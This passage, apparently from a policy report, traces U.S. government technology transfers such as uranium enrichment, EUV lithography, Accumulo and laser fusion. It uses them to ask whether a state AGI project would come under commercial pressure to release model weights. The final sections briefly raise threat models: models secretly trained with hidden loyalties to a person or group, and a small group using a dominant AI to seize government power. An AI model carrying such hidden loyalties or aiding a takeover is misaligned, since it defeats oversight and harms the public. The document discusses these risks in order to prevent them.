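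Continued public ownership might not have prevented this. In 1996, when the government still owned USEC, Russia offered to raise the next year's deliveries from 10 tonnes to 18. USEC agreed to only 12 and, according to Neff's Arms Control Association article, did not tell officials about the larger offer. Its managers were already preparing for a sale, and that influenced their decisions.

### Chip lithography: American research and a Dutch monopoly

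Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuits on silicon using light with a far shorter wavelength than visible light, because shorter wavelengths can print finer circuits. *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998) reports that national laboratories developed it in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme.

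When the Energy Department cut back the work, American chipmakers feared the technology would be lost. In March 1997 a consortium led by Intel, with Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, signed a CRADA with the Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories. The companies promised $250 million, and the total eventually reached $300 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation*. Industry was paying to keep a government research team together, the reverse of the usual direction of support.

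Intel wanted the best possible machines and cared little who built them. American firms had less than 10 per cent of the world market for steppers, the machines that print the circuits. Nikon of Japan had 50 per cent and ASML of the Netherlands had 10 per cent, so the consortium planned to bring in both. Government Executive (1997) reported that Ultratech Stepper, a Californian manufacturer, took its objections to Washington. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), four Democratic congressmen complained that the plan would give foreign companies "serious and unprecedented access" to defence laboratories.

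The consortium's supporters replied that it was paying for the research and could therefore choose its own suppliers. The law allowed this, because its preference for American manufacture did not exclude foreign-owned companies.

Energy Secretary Federico Peña offered the critics a compromise, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*. The consortium would license American and foreign toolmakers on equal terms, and foreign companies would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. Ultratech's chief executive predicted that using a foreign company to assemble the machines would begin the "ultimate destruction" of the American lithography business.

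He was largely right about lithography. ASML joined the programme in 1999 and bought Silicon Valley Group, one of the few remaining American stepper makers, in 2001. It then spent most of two decades turning the laboratories' prototype into a machine that could run in a factory. Chipmakers began using its EUV machines for large-scale production around 2019, and ASML is still the only company that sells them. All makers of the most advanced AI chips depend on it.

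It is harder to say that the United States made a mistake. American toolmakers were already too small to be obvious candidates to commercialize EUV, and Nikon, the company critics feared most, never brought an EUV machine to market. American chip designers have benefited greatly from ASML's success. Washington also kept some influence over who can buy the machines, partly because they contain American components. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has since 2019 refused to let ASML sell them to China.

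That influence depends on how hard the machines are to build. Even with the patents and the prototype, ASML needed many years and a large network of specialised suppliers to build them. A company that received a model's weights could start using them the same day. Export controls on EUV machines can work because each machine is enormous and there is only one seller, but copies of a file would be harder to track.

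The consortium gained its influence over EUV because the government had stopped paying for most of the work. If Congress cut an AGI project's computing budget, a company that offered to cover the shortfall could ask for a similar say in who received the results.

### Accumulo: an intelligence agency gives away its software

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, built a database called Accumulo to handle very large collections of data. The agency based the design on Google's BigTable. Accumulo's main innovation was a security label on each item, so that analysts searching the same table saw only the items they had permission to see.

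In 2011 the NSA gave the code for Accumulo to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that manages open-source projects. It did so because it thought the software would interest other parts of government, health care and industries concerned with privacy, according to Route Fifty's *Is NSA's Accumulo open source or Google knock-off?* (2012). Nobody had to negotiate a CRADA or an exclusive licence, because the agency chose to release the code.

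Former NSA staff founded a company called Sqrrl the following year. Dice's *Sqrrl’s New Analytics Platform Based on NSA Tech* (2013) reported that by 2013 the company was selling an analytics product built on Accumulo. The founders did not need special permission, because anyone could use the code, but they had the advantage of already knowing how it worked. Sqrrl later moved into tools for detecting hackers, and Amazon bought it in 2018.

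Some senators objected to Accumulo because they worried about government software competing with private products, not about secrecy. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *The Accumulo Challenge, Part I* (2012) reproduces a section of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2013. The section would have stopped the Defense Department from using Accumulo after September 2013 unless the department's chief information officer certified, for example, that there was no viable commercial open-source alternative with wide industry support. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, an open-source software company, questioned whether Congress needed to legislate and thought the bill could discourage future releases.

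An agency that builds its own AI model could face the same complaint. Companies that sell models might lobby Congress to make the agency buy theirs, and the agency could more easily justify its project if outsiders were using its model. But the Senate proposal could have limited only the Defense Department's use of Accumulo. Everyone else would have kept their copies, and the NSA still lists the software on its public website.

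Accumulo is the closest of these cases to an open-weight release, but it is a better precedent for publishing the software that manages a training run. The NSA could publish its database software without the intelligence stored in it, whereas a model's abilities are in its weights, so an agency that releases the weights also releases any sensitive abilities.

### The flow battery: a licence that nobody watched

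A vanadium flow battery stores energy in tanks of liquid, which makes it suitable for backing up a power grid. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a contractor-operated laboratory in Washington state, developed an improved liquid for these batteries. Gary Yang, a scientist who had worked on the batteries there since around 2007, became a founder of UniEnergy Technologies, according to InvestigateWest's *WA battery maker faces accusations it gave U.S.-owned tech to China*. The company licensed the laboratory's technology.

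At first this looked like what Congress had wanted from technology transfer. In June 2017 the laboratory announced that it and UniEnergy had won a federal award for green chemistry (PNNL, 2017). One of the company's batteries had just gone into service at a substation in Everett, Washington.

An investigation by NPR (2022) and a regional partner found that the battery technology had reached a Chinese manufacturer through a sublicence in 2017 and a transfer of the licence in 2021. UniEnergy's American warehouse closed and its employees lost their jobs, while a company in Dalian made the batteries. Several American companies had also tried to get a licence.

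The licence required manufacturing in the United States, but the government did not enforce this requirement in time. The Energy Department ended the Chinese company's licence only after NPR sent the department a written timeline of events. The department's own investigators blamed frequent staff turnover and poor record-keeping for the laboratory's failure to keep track of UniEnergy, according to E&E News' *DOE*.

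The department also began to check whether other licensees had broken their manufacturing promises. It had made its most important rule change earlier, in June 2021, when it issued a determination requiring its approval before certain transfers of funded inventions take effect. The requirement covers inventions made under newer funding agreements, so it could not fix old licences. It also depends on officials finding out about a transfer, which the laboratory had failed to do.

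A licence to model weights would be harder to supervise than the battery licence. The battery factory was a large building that reporters could identify, and its owners made no secret of it, whereas a licensee could copy weights to a data centre abroad without leaving any visible sign. Revoking a weights licence would also be no more effective than ending the battery licence was. The Chinese company lost only its legal permission, since its engineers still knew how to make the batteries. A licensee that had kept a copy of the weights would likewise lose only its legal permission to use them.

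### The weapons laboratories after the Cold War

The Energy Department's Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories are responsible for the science behind American nuclear weapons. Before 1989 the department was reluctant to let its laboratories work with industry. Schacht and McLoughlin report that companies complained that headquarters could take two years to approve an agreement, and that officials cited national security even when a technology was clearly going to civilian users.

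The 1989 act that allowed contractor-operated laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) came as the Cold War was ending and the laboratories, with less weapons work, needed new missions. The Clinton administration also wanted federal research to make American industry more competitive. The Scientist's *In Hot Pursuit Of Post-Cold War Survival, Weapons Labs Seek Industrial Partnerships* counted more than 100 CRADAs between the three weapons laboratories and industries such as cars, aerospace and textiles. By 1998, the Energy Department's laboratories had signed about 3,000.

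This growth happened even though headquarters kept what GAO described in 1993 as a tightly controlled, centralised approval process. Funding turned out to matter more than the approval process. Congress removed the separate budget for CRADAs at the department's civilian laboratories in 1994 and greatly reduced the one for the defence laboratories. The number of new CRADAs halved between 1995 and 1998, according to *Senate Report 107-30*. An official review, the Galvin Commission, had also warned the laboratories against becoming "job shops" for private companies, according to Gottlieb's *Weapons Labs*.

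The legal duty to pursue technology transfer had not changed. When GAO surveyed twelve of the department's laboratories for a 2002 report, managers at most of them named the lack of dedicated funding as the main obstacle. The laboratories still worked with outsiders, but had moved from joint research towards work that outside sponsors paid for in full. An AGI laboratory that lost its partnership budget might do the same, and its sponsors would then have more influence over what it worked on.

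The laboratories continued their classified work and kept their weapon designs secret while they helped companies make better chips and materials. Some of the civilian work was also useful to the weapons programme. For example, several laboratories worked with companies including DuPont and the supercomputer maker Cray on software for simulating large molecules, and the same expertise could help the laboratories simulate nuclear explosions.

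The weapons laboratories could share some of their work and withhold the rest because a warhead and a molecular simulation are different things. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AGI laboratory to do the same, but a general-purpose model is harder to divide, because the same weights that help a chemist find a new drug may also help someone make a poison. The laboratory could put safeguards on hosted access or train a less capable model for outside use. It could not give a company a copy of the full model with the dangerous knowledge reliably left out.

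### Laser fusion: a new company beside the weapons programme

Livermore is now attempting a much larger transfer. Its National Ignition Facility fires lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. The government built it mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. In December 2022 it became the first laboratory to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. That result made investors much more interested in the technique.

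Two of the facility's research leaders, Annie Kritcher and Mike Dunne, co-founded Inertia Enterprises to build a power plant based on this approach. The company raised $450 million in February 2026, according to *Laser fusion startup Inertia Enterprises raises $450M for pilot plant* (2026). Two months later, Livermore and Inertia announced agreements that combined most of the legal routes available to a laboratory. DanvilleSanRamon's *LLNL enters landmark partnership with commercial fusion company* (2026) lists a CRADA, two sponsored research projects and a licence to nearly 200 patents, with exclusive rights to some key inventions.

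The CRADA covers lasers, optical materials and manufacturing methods, according to Nuclear News' *LLNL and Inertia sign R&D partnership agreements* (2026). The laboratory, LLNL, calls the partnership unique in the history of the national laboratories. The head of the Energy Department's fusion office praised it as a way to move "from breakthrough to deployment". Inertia says the partners have since developed a way to make the frozen fuel layer inside each capsule in hours instead of days, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Inertia and LLNL accelerate fuel manufacturing*.

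Nobody can yet judge the outcome, because Inertia has not built a power plant. But the deal shows how an AGI spin-out might come about. A public laboratory achieves a famous result, some of its leading researchers start a company, and investors commit a large sum before the laboratory announces the licence. The laboratory could still refuse the licence, but that would disappoint its own scientists, their investors and a department that wanted a commercial success.

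The department had also declassified much of the research on laser fusion in the early 1990s, decades before Inertia's licence, so officials had plenty of time to decide what was safe to share. They would have less time with a successful AGI model, because the researchers who built it would probably want to start their company within months.

### What left, and what the government kept

| Case | What outsiders received | What the government kept | Could it reverse the transfer? |
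|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | A business, leases on two plants and a laser process | Ownership of the plants | Partly; it could take back the plants and appoint another buyer for the Russian fuel |
| EUV lithography | Inventions, a prototype and know-how | Some influence over exports | No |
| Accumulo | The complete code | The intelligence data | No |
| Flow battery | A patent licence and know-how | The power to end the licence | Only the legal permission |
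| Weapons-laboratory CRADAs | Research results in agreed fields | Weapon designs | Only as each agreement allowed |
| Laser fusion | Patent licences and joint research | Classified weapons research | Only as the licence allows |

The technology transfer statutes explain only part of this history. They supplied the legal route for the CRADAs and the battery licence, but the sale of USEC required two laws of its own, and the NSA released Accumulo by choice. The push for transfer usually came from people who needed money or a new purpose. Livermore and Sandia had lost Cold War work, the chipmakers wanted better machines, and USEC's managers and advisers expected to be paid more. Anyone predicting whether an AGI project would license its model should therefore look at its budget and its managers' incentives as closely as at its legal duties.

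Most of the safeguards protected American jobs and factories. Peña's two-year rule, the battery licence and the Treasury's agreement with USEC all concerned where production would take place. This made sense for chips and batteries, but a rule about factories would not stop an American company from misusing a model in America.

Outsiders also did much of the enforcement. Reporters exposed the battery transfer, and a trade union went to court to find out how USEC's board had made its decision. Neither would have learned much about a classified project. The same work on an AGI project would require inspectors who have security clearances and are independent of anyone who gains from the licence.

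These cases cannot show how often strategic technologies leave government hands, because the technology left in all of them. Most are well documented because the transfer caused a controversy, whereas Congress rarely holds a hearing when a laboratory quietly refuses to grant a licence. To work out the rate, a historian would have to list everything the laboratories considered sensitive in, say, 1989 and find out what became of each item, but much of that list would be secret.

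Nuclear weapon designs are the most important omission. The weapons laboratories have signed a great many agreements with companies since 1989, yet no company sells warheads designed from their files. Naval reactor technology has stayed under similarly close control, with an exemption from the CRADA law to help. The government can clearly keep a technology off the market for decades when it is determined to do so. (Keeping it from spies is another matter, since Soviet agents stole the design of the first plutonium bomb in 1945.)

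An AGI model would lack two advantages that help keep nuclear weapon designs in government hands. The Atomic Energy Act treats weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, whereas officials would have to decide to classify a model. Companies also have little reason to lobby for a warhead design, because it has no lawful civilian market, but almost every large company would have a use for an AGI model. In that respect the model would be more like uranium enrichment or laser fusion, which have both military and civilian uses. The government eventually helped a private company enter each of those fields.

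## How much federally funded technology is actually commercialised?

Few federally funded inventions become products. The Energy Department asks the organisations it funds what has happened to their inventions, and its officials told GAO that about 11 per cent of the inventions on record had been licensed and about 2 per cent had reached commercial use. Some of the others are recent and may still be commercialised. Even so, these figures alone suggest that an AGI project's inventions would stay in the laboratory.

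### What funding recipients do with their inventions

The GAO study, published in April 2026, covered 50,260 inventions that funding recipients disclosed to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The records came from iEdison, the government's online reporting system. GAO also interviewed officials at seven university technology transfer offices, three businesses and eight groups that represent or advise recipients.

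Recipients declined title to 21 per cent of these inventions. They gave low commercial potential as the reason in 72 per cent of those cases, and said that the invention could not be patented in only 10 per cent. Several people GAO interviewed said that a key question is whether the recipient can find a licensee.

The 21 per cent figure probably understates the share of inventions that recipients will eventually give up, because they can ask for longer than the usual two years to decide. They were still considering 38 per cent of the inventions from 2024. Of those from 2020, they were still considering only 8 per cent and had declined 27 per cent. Electing title means only that the recipient thinks a patent may be worth paying for, not that the invention has reached the market.

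Small companies declined title to 8 per cent of their inventions, compared with 28 per cent for large companies. The co-founder of one small firm told GAO that it always elects title because its business is to develop technologies it can patent and license. Larger organisations may decline more often because they are better at judging the market or prefer another form of protection.

Software can be transferred successfully even when the funding recipient declines title to the invention. Some recipients told GAO that copyright or trade secrecy suits software better than a patent, and the miscellaneous reasons for declining title included a plan to release the software as open source. If a university published a model's code and weights but declined to patent the training method, iEdison would record the method as an unwanted invention, even though anyone could download the model.

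Recipients complained that agencies ask for the same information in different ways, and that annual reports on how inventions are used take a lot of time. One university hired an extra full-time employee to write them. Agencies can also be slow to respond. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency took an average of 460 days to answer requests for more time to elect title, while the Energy Department took two days.

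Unreported inventions are a bigger problem for measuring commercialisation. Recipients cannot use iEdison to state that an award produced no inventions, so when none are reported, officials cannot easily tell whether there were none or the recipient failed to report them. GAO could not determine how often inventions go unreported. Its main analysis also leaves out inventions by federal employees, nearly all NASA-funded inventions and much of the Defense Department's research.

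### What the laboratories license

The statistics for federal laboratories are older. The latest government-wide summary is NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2020* (2022). NCSES, the government's science statistics centre, reports in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer* that NIST had issued no newer one when NCSES prepared its 2026 indicators. Individual agencies still publish their own reports. The Department of the Interior (2026), for example, counted 16 new invention disclosures, 39 active licences and 31 CRADAs in fiscal year 2025.

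The table compares the Energy Department's laboratories with the total for all federal laboratories in NIST's summary, which covers government-operated and contractor-operated sites. Some agencies could not supply every figure.

| Fiscal year 2020 | All federal laboratories | Energy Department | Energy Department's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New invention disclosures | 5,965 | 2,021 | 34% |
| Patents issued | 2,623 | 929 | 35% |
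| Active licences of all kinds | 8,865 | 4,862 | 55% |
| Active licences to inventions | 4,087 | 816 | 20% |
| Active CRADAs | 13,271 | 1,132 | 9% |
| Licence income | $95.2 million | $24.8 million | 26% |
| Laboratory research and development funding | $64.6 billion | $8.4 billion | 13% |

Licence income came to about 15 cents for every $100 of laboratory research funding, and 29 cents at the Energy Department. This is a poor measure of public benefit, because a free licence can be very useful and the laboratories do not exist to earn royalties. It is a better guide to their financial incentive to license, which is very small for most laboratories. A single model earning $10 billion a year would bring in about 100 times the total licence income of all federal laboratories in 2020.

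The income is also unstable. It was $181 million in fiscal year 2017, according to NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer Fiscal Year 2017* (2021), and nearly halved over the next three years. Most of the fall occurred at the Department of Health and Human Services, where income dropped from $135 million to $54 million. A drop that large suggests that a few valuable licences were earning much of the money.

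Only 816 of the Energy Department's 4,862 active licences were for inventions. The other 4,046 covered other intellectual property, presumably including a good deal of software, and earned about $3.7 million in total, an average of less than $1,000 each. The department's laboratories are therefore used to licensing things other than inventions, a category that probably includes model weights. But these licences have been worth so little that they are almost no guide to how a laboratory would behave if one were worth billions.

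Licence counts also miss software that laboratories give away. NCSES found that federal agencies' employees made almost 20,000 contributions to software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between 2009 and 2024. The Energy Department accounted for 52 per cent of them. An open-weight model would likewise reach many users without adding to licence income.

NIST includes Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the Energy Department's total but does not give separate figures for them, so the summary does not show whether laboratories that do a lot of secret work license less than the others. That comparison would be especially useful for predicting what an AGI laboratory would do.

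### Did the laws change what laboratories do?

Link, Siegel and Van Fleet (2011), in *Public science and public innovation*, compared patenting before and after the 1980 acts at Sandia, a weapons laboratory, and at NIST's own laboratories. The acts alone do not seem to have increased patenting. It rose after the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created financial incentives and the laboratories put their own resources into technology transfer.

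That result fits the decline in the weapons laboratories' CRADAs after Congress cut their funding. However, two laboratories are a small sample. The 1986 act also dealt mainly with government-operated laboratories, so there is less reason to expect that it had much effect at Sandia, which a contractor runs.

In *Reinventing public R&D* (2001), Jaffe and Lerner compared patenting by national laboratories with patenting by research universities. Before the reforms of the 1980s, the Energy Department's laboratories obtained far fewer patents per research dollar than the average university. By the late 1990s the two rates were about equal, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Stimulating Commercialization in Government Laboratories* (1999).

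The laboratories could have caught up by patenting trivial ideas, so Jaffe and Lerner also checked how often other patents cited the laboratories' patents, a rough measure of an invention's importance. *Privatizing R&D*, the working-paper version of the study, reports that the quality of the laboratories' patents stayed the same or improved as their number grew, while the quality of university patents did not hold up as well.

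This is good evidence that the laboratories changed, but weaker evidence that the laws caused the change. The universities are an imperfect comparison group because Bayh-Dole applied to them too. Congress changed the rules for the whole country, so no similar American laboratories remained under the old ones. The end of the Cold War also pushed the weapons laboratories towards civilian work in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in patenting in, say, 1990 was due to the laws.

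Studies of universities face the same difficulty. Morriss and Meiners report that universities received 390 patents in 1980 and more than 3,000 a year three decades later, and Sampat (2003) calls the growth in patenting and licensing "dramatic". Mowery, Nelson, Sampat and Ziedonis compared three leading universities in *The Growth of Patenting and Licensing by U.S. Universities* (2001) to find out how much of this growth was due to Bayh-Dole. Stanford and the University of California had been licensing inventions before 1980, while Columbia became active only afterwards. The researchers concluded that the act was one of several causes, along with the expansion of biomedical research and court rulings that made its results easier to patent.

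Most of this research measures patents, which are easier to count than products. Morriss and Meiners cite a 2010 study by AUTM, the technology transfer association, that identified 657 products from university research, along with more than 5,000 licences and 650 new companies. They do not consider 657 products a large number.

The finding about incentives is the most useful one for an AGI project. If the 1980 duties had little effect at Sandia until financial incentives were added, an agency could probably reduce the pressure to license a model by limiting what staff and laboratories earn from it. The agency would have much less influence over what outside companies offered them.

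### The argument over Bayh-Dole's success

Supporters of Bayh-Dole judge it by much larger numbers. The Bayh-Dole Coalition credits the act and the university licensing system that grew around it with 6.5 million jobs, $1.9 trillion in gross industrial output and more than 19,000 start-ups over three decades. The *2026 Faces of American Innovation Report* (2026) uses the same figures for jobs and start-ups but puts the contribution to GDP at $1 trillion. Both dollar figures can be right because gross output counts a component when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished product, while GDP counts it only once. ITIF's *Comments to NIST on Rights to Federally Funded Inventions* (2021) quotes The Economist calling the act possibly America's "most inspired piece of legislation" in half a century.

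These totals show that university inventions matter to the economy, but they do not measure what the act added. Universities licensed some inventions before 1980 and, even without the act, would presumably have licensed more as biomedical research grew. Some of the people in the 6.5 million jobs would otherwise have found other work. The totals also mainly cover academic research, so they provide little information about federal laboratories.

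More recent figures suggest that university licensing is no longer growing. Universities signed 7,813 new licences in 2024, about 10 per cent fewer than at the 2021 peak, according to NCSES. They launched 962 start-ups to develop their technology, down from 1,119 in 2020. Such companies have made up less than 0.2 per cent of new American firms each year, although a few can become extremely valuable.

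In *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026), Thomas Woodson accepts much of the case for the Bayh-Dole Act but thinks it has outlived its usefulness. He argues that it led universities to move resources from teaching to commercialisation. Disputes between universities and companies over the value of intellectual property may also have held back commercialisation in some fields. He notes that agencies increasingly avoid the act by using other transaction agreements.

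Woodson doesn't estimate how much technology would have reached the market under different rules, so he does not refute the advocates' totals. His stronger point is about who benefits. He would let start-ups use federally funded patents free of charge until they had recovered their early costs. They would then pay the government perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of net profits until they had repaid some multiple of its investment. Companies with very high revenue, for example more than $500 million a year, would pay about 20 per cent of their profits until the patents expired.

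The free period is meant for inventions that need years of work before anyone buys them. A company that licensed a frontier model might hardly need it. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, a company would take in $500 million in about three days.

### Why a frontier model would not be an average invention

The average federally funded invention is an early idea with no ready buyer. An organisation representing small businesses told GAO that its members have less trouble with reporting rules than with the "valley of death", the period between early development and commercial success when funding is scarce. A finished frontier model would be past that stage. Companies could use it as soon as they had the weights and enough computing power, and the success of commercial models shows that customers would pay.

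Averages also hide how unequal the returns are. The Scientist's *Taxpayers Should Cover Portion of Patent Costs*, an opinion piece, says that only a handful of universities, those with blockbuster inventions, earn enough from licences to cover the cost of technology transfer, while the rest break even or lose money. A state-built AGI model would belong with the blockbusters, so the record of typical patents would be a poor guide to its future.

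The 11 per cent licensing rate is therefore the wrong number to apply to a model that many companies want, because it depends both on how often anyone wants an invention and on how often the owner agrees to license it. A better predictor would be how often laboratories refuse qualified applicants, but neither GAO nor NIST reports that figure. If laboratories rarely refuse, the low overall rate reflects a lack of requests, and a model in great demand would probably be licensed.

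Weak demand has also given laboratories time to review an invention's risks. A technology transfer office may spend two years looking for a buyer, and for most inventions it never has to refuse anyone. With a frontier model, the first requests might arrive before the safety tests were finished, and applicants would have good reason to press for a quick answer because models go out of date within months.

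Demand would be lower for some parts of a project than for others. Companies might badly want the model's weights, but few might license a patented training method if their own methods were equally good. If the project fell well behind commercial developers, even its model would be more like an ordinary laboratory invention, and it might stay in government hands because nobody else wanted it.

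## Would these pressures weaken the safety case for a government project?

The main attraction of building AGI inside the government is that a state project could be more careful than a company. A company that delays a model may lose customers to competitors. An agency could ignore market deadlines, spend longer on testing, and guard the weights with help from the intelligence services. But the project could lose some of that advantage if companies were asking for the weights before testing had finished.

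### The case for one project

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) contains one of the best-known versions of this argument. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, that the leading companies would merge into it more or less voluntarily, and that the core researchers would move to a secure site. No such project exists yet, though his deadline hasn't passed.

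Aschenbrenner described AI companies as start-ups with the usual commercial incentives, and feared that competition would make them all race through the most dangerous stage of development. A project with a clear lead could use some of it to solve safety problems, for example by postponing a training run for three months if test results were ambiguous. He was not confident that a government would make such decisions well, but he thought start-ups would be worse at them.

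He also thought that no private company could protect its weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that companies may be unable to do this without government help. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company had reached the third level as of 2024, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign state requires the fourth or fifth.

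For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that investors will pay for more capable models but not for enough security or control. They want the government to fund security and control directly. They also want the country to keep the option of not building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if it probably could not be controlled. An agency could choose that option more easily than a company whose investors had paid for superintelligence to be built.

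Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is more sceptical. A merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also has benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and may publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights, so the effect on the international race and on security is unclear. The paper tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

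In 2026 the case for public ownership has often rested on distrust of the companies' owners. Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that these owners control a weapon of mass destruction and should be paid nothing for it. He would take the companies from them using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President power over industry for national defence. Schneier and Sanders object to companies competing to excite investors with ever larger training runs. They would have a public owner limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

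Other proposals stop short of a takeover. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and preliminary talks by Trump administration officials about taking shares or a cut of the profits. The article opposes all these ideas because officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. It supports broad taxes and general regulation instead.

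Part-ownership would also do little for safety. A company half owned by the government would still have customers, competitors and deadlines, and the government would share the profit from responding to these pressures.

### How commercial pressure could return

The objection to the safety case has four steps:

1. Public funding brings the project under a policy of transferring technology to outside users.
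2. Contractors and staff can gain when the project releases its results.
3. The project needs private companies for talent and computing power, and they want something in return.
4. Commercial pressure therefore returns, and the project becomes less careful.

The transfer policy is written into law, although it applies much more weakly to weights than to inventions. Under the royalty and employment rules, staff and contractors could almost certainly gain from release. It is harder to say how much these pressures would influence a decision about a dangerous model, because the evidence is indirect. Patenting at Sandia rose after Congress introduced financial incentives, and USEC's managers kept a larger Russian offer secret from officials while preparing to sell the company.

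The need for private partners is well supported, even by people who want a government project. Harris and Harris expected the biggest data-centre companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They thought a secure national project would cost significantly more. Congress could fund the project, but they doubted it would do so before AI was obviously dangerous, which might be too late. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted also thought the government would run such a project badly from day to day.

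According to The Cairo Review, a takeover would also raise legal questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that the government could not resolve quickly. Officials in a hurry would probably sign contracts with the companies instead.

Harris and Harris would openly give private investors a reason to want sales. If the project developed a model it knew it could sell securely, the profits would go to the investors who had funded the companies. The project would also need an economic "offramp", a way for its technology to reach the market. They would put the Energy Department in overall charge, and they mention a consortium of federally funded research centres as one option. If these included the department's own contractor-operated laboratories, the project could inherit the laboratories' contractual mission to pursue technology transfer.

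Aschenbrenner also expected the companies in the project to develop civilian products privately once the initial danger had passed. His precedent was Boeing, which built long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. But he did not explain who would decide that the danger had passed, and companies with products ready to sell would want that decision made early.

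The conclusion that the project would become less careful is an inference that depends heavily on whether private developers keep working outside it. If the state project were the only one in the West, it would lose few customers by delaying a release. Forethought points out that such a project would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. If private laboratories continued, as they have alongside the Genesis Mission, a state-built model could lose much of its commercial value within months. A partner with the right to deploy it would then have good reason to press for early release.

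Pressure to release a model is also different from pressure to train one quickly. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about a race during development, while the transfer laws apply to results that already exist. A laboratory that wanted royalties could still train slowly. But if licence income paid for its next training run, or a partner had promised customers a new model by a certain date, the desire to sell would affect the training schedule.

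The threat to security is more direct, because a thief would need to steal only the least secure copy of the weights. The government could meet RAND's highest security level at its own site and still lose the model through a licensee that met only the second-lowest.

### Replies to the objection

The law gives agencies wide discretion to refuse a licence, so a state project would not have to release its model. But officials might still want to release it. Discretion protects a safety decision only while the people in charge are willing to refuse, and a new agency head might have different priorities.

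A better reply is that the government has employed companies on nuclear weapons work for decades without letting them sell the product. Aschenbrenner notes that companies help to develop components of nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. Under a similar rule for an AGI project, companies could supply chips, data centres and parts of the training code, but only the government would hold the finished weights. However, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his proposal would give companies a much larger role than they have ever had with weapons of mass destruction.

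The comparison with the nuclear weapons programme also has limits. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a general-purpose model. The programme has never released its weapons to the public, so its record can't show how officials under pressure would decide when a model is safe enough to release.

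The most persuasive reply is that private laboratories face more commercial pressure than a state project would. An agency could refuse every licence and still receive its budget, while a private developer that refused every customer would soon run out of money, even if its directors cared about safety. Some commercial pressure on a state project would not, by itself, make private development safer.

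Private companies sometimes hold a model back, though, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos. The government also has reasons to take risks. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. A private company could at least argue with the government about such limits, whereas a state laboratory would have to obey its own department.

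National rivalry could also create deadlines. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Harris and Harris want strong controls but also stress the need for speed because they expect China to compete. A project without investor deadlines might therefore still face military ones.

The comparison should also include regulated private development. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. Those regulators would have no product of their own to sell. A government that owned the model would need to create the same independence within its own project, and its reviewers might find it harder to say no to colleagues than to a company.

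### Why some transfer could make people safer

Secrecy can also leave people unprotected, though the objection treats release mainly as a danger. AI can now find a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers need AI to find and repair them fast enough. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. If a state project kept its best model entirely to itself, hospitals and banks could be defenceless when someone else built a similar one. Attackers could also use a released model, so the people who maintain critical software should get access first.

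Outsiders might also find problems that the project's staff had missed or hidden. Forethought worries that a single project would leave few independent experts able to expose misconduct. It is especially concerned about "secret loyalties", where someone has secretly trained a model to serve a particular person or group. Independent researchers with enough access could test for this. They would be more useful if they had no financial interest in the model, but that is not a criterion for choosing licensees under the transfer laws.

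A broader concern is that if one project controlled the most capable AI, a few people might use it to seize control of the government. Aschenbrenner thinks the courts, the Constitution and the norms of the armed forces are the best protection against this, since they have restrained the government for centuries. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it was powerful enough. Harris and Harris, who support a government-backed project, also warn that tight security would leave a very small group in control of it.

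Forethought's suggested remedy is a kind of technology transfer. The central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. In a related proposal, a leading developer would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware) of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage without requiring it to share its newest model.

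Some researchers would make commerce part of the design from the start. In a Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar discusses an international coalition modeled on Intelsat, which governments set up to run communications satellites. The coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. It would accept commercial pressure in exchange for wider access and shared control.

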